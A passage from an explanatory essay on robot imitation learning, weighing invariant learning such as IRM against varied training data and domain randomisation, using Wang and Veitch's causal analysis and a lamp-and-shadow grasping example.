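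Neither the tests of ProMix (Sima and colleagues) nor those of Invariant Policy Optimization (Sonar and colleagues) included a version with more varied data.

None of these experiments compares an invariance penalty, worst-case training and domain randomisation together. A fair test would give each method the same number of demonstrations and the same amount of tuning. It would also need several training runs per method, because repeated trials of one trained policy do not show how much results vary between training runs.

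### Why varied data may work

Supporters of invariant learning can reply that varied data work because they supply the environments that the invariance theorems require. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, 100 training homes can rule out predictors that depend on up to 99 environment-dependent dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do as well as IRM if the homes cover the possible conditions well enough.

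Wang and Veitch (2022) give a formal basis for part of this reply in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. In their model, a hidden factor $Z$, such as lighting, affects the image but not the right answer. $Z$ and the answer are still correlated because they share a cause, whose distribution differs between environments.

Suppose a set of image changes alters only the effects of $Z$ and can produce every possible value of $Z$. Wang and Veitch prove that ordinary training on the altered images then finds the best predictor unaffected by $Z$, provided that no part of the image depends on $Z$ and the answer jointly. This last condition is unnecessary if training also forces the representation to stay the same after each change.

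The result holds for every causal structure their model allows. The original form of IRM matches only one of these structures, in which the relevant part of the image contains the causes of the answer. When the answer causes the relevant part of the image, IRM usually needs the data reweighted so that each answer is equally common in every environment.

The shadow in the cup task violates the condition for ordinary training because its position depends on both the lamp and the chosen grasp, so randomising the lamp makes the weight on the shadow small but never zero. Wang and Veitch also acknowledge that real augmentation can rarely produce every value of a nuisance, and that some changes alter the right answer. For example, changing a bird's colour may change its species.

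For the same reason, some large datasets may help little. If the lamp were in the same place in a hundred kitchens, ERM's weight on the shadow would stay near 15/16, however many demonstrations came from each. If the lamp's position differs between kitchens but never changes within one, a large network could learn to recognise each kitchen and correct for its lamp, but still fail in a new kitchen. Moving the lamp between episodes within each kitchen prevents this.

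Researchers could test the reply directly by training with both ERM and IRM on the same total number of demonstrations, collected from increasing numbers of kitchens. If variety supplies the same information as IRM's penalty, any advantage of IRM should shrink as more nuisances vary independently of the right action. That advantage should remain for nuisances that nobody can randomise but whose relation to the action differs between the recorded kitchens.
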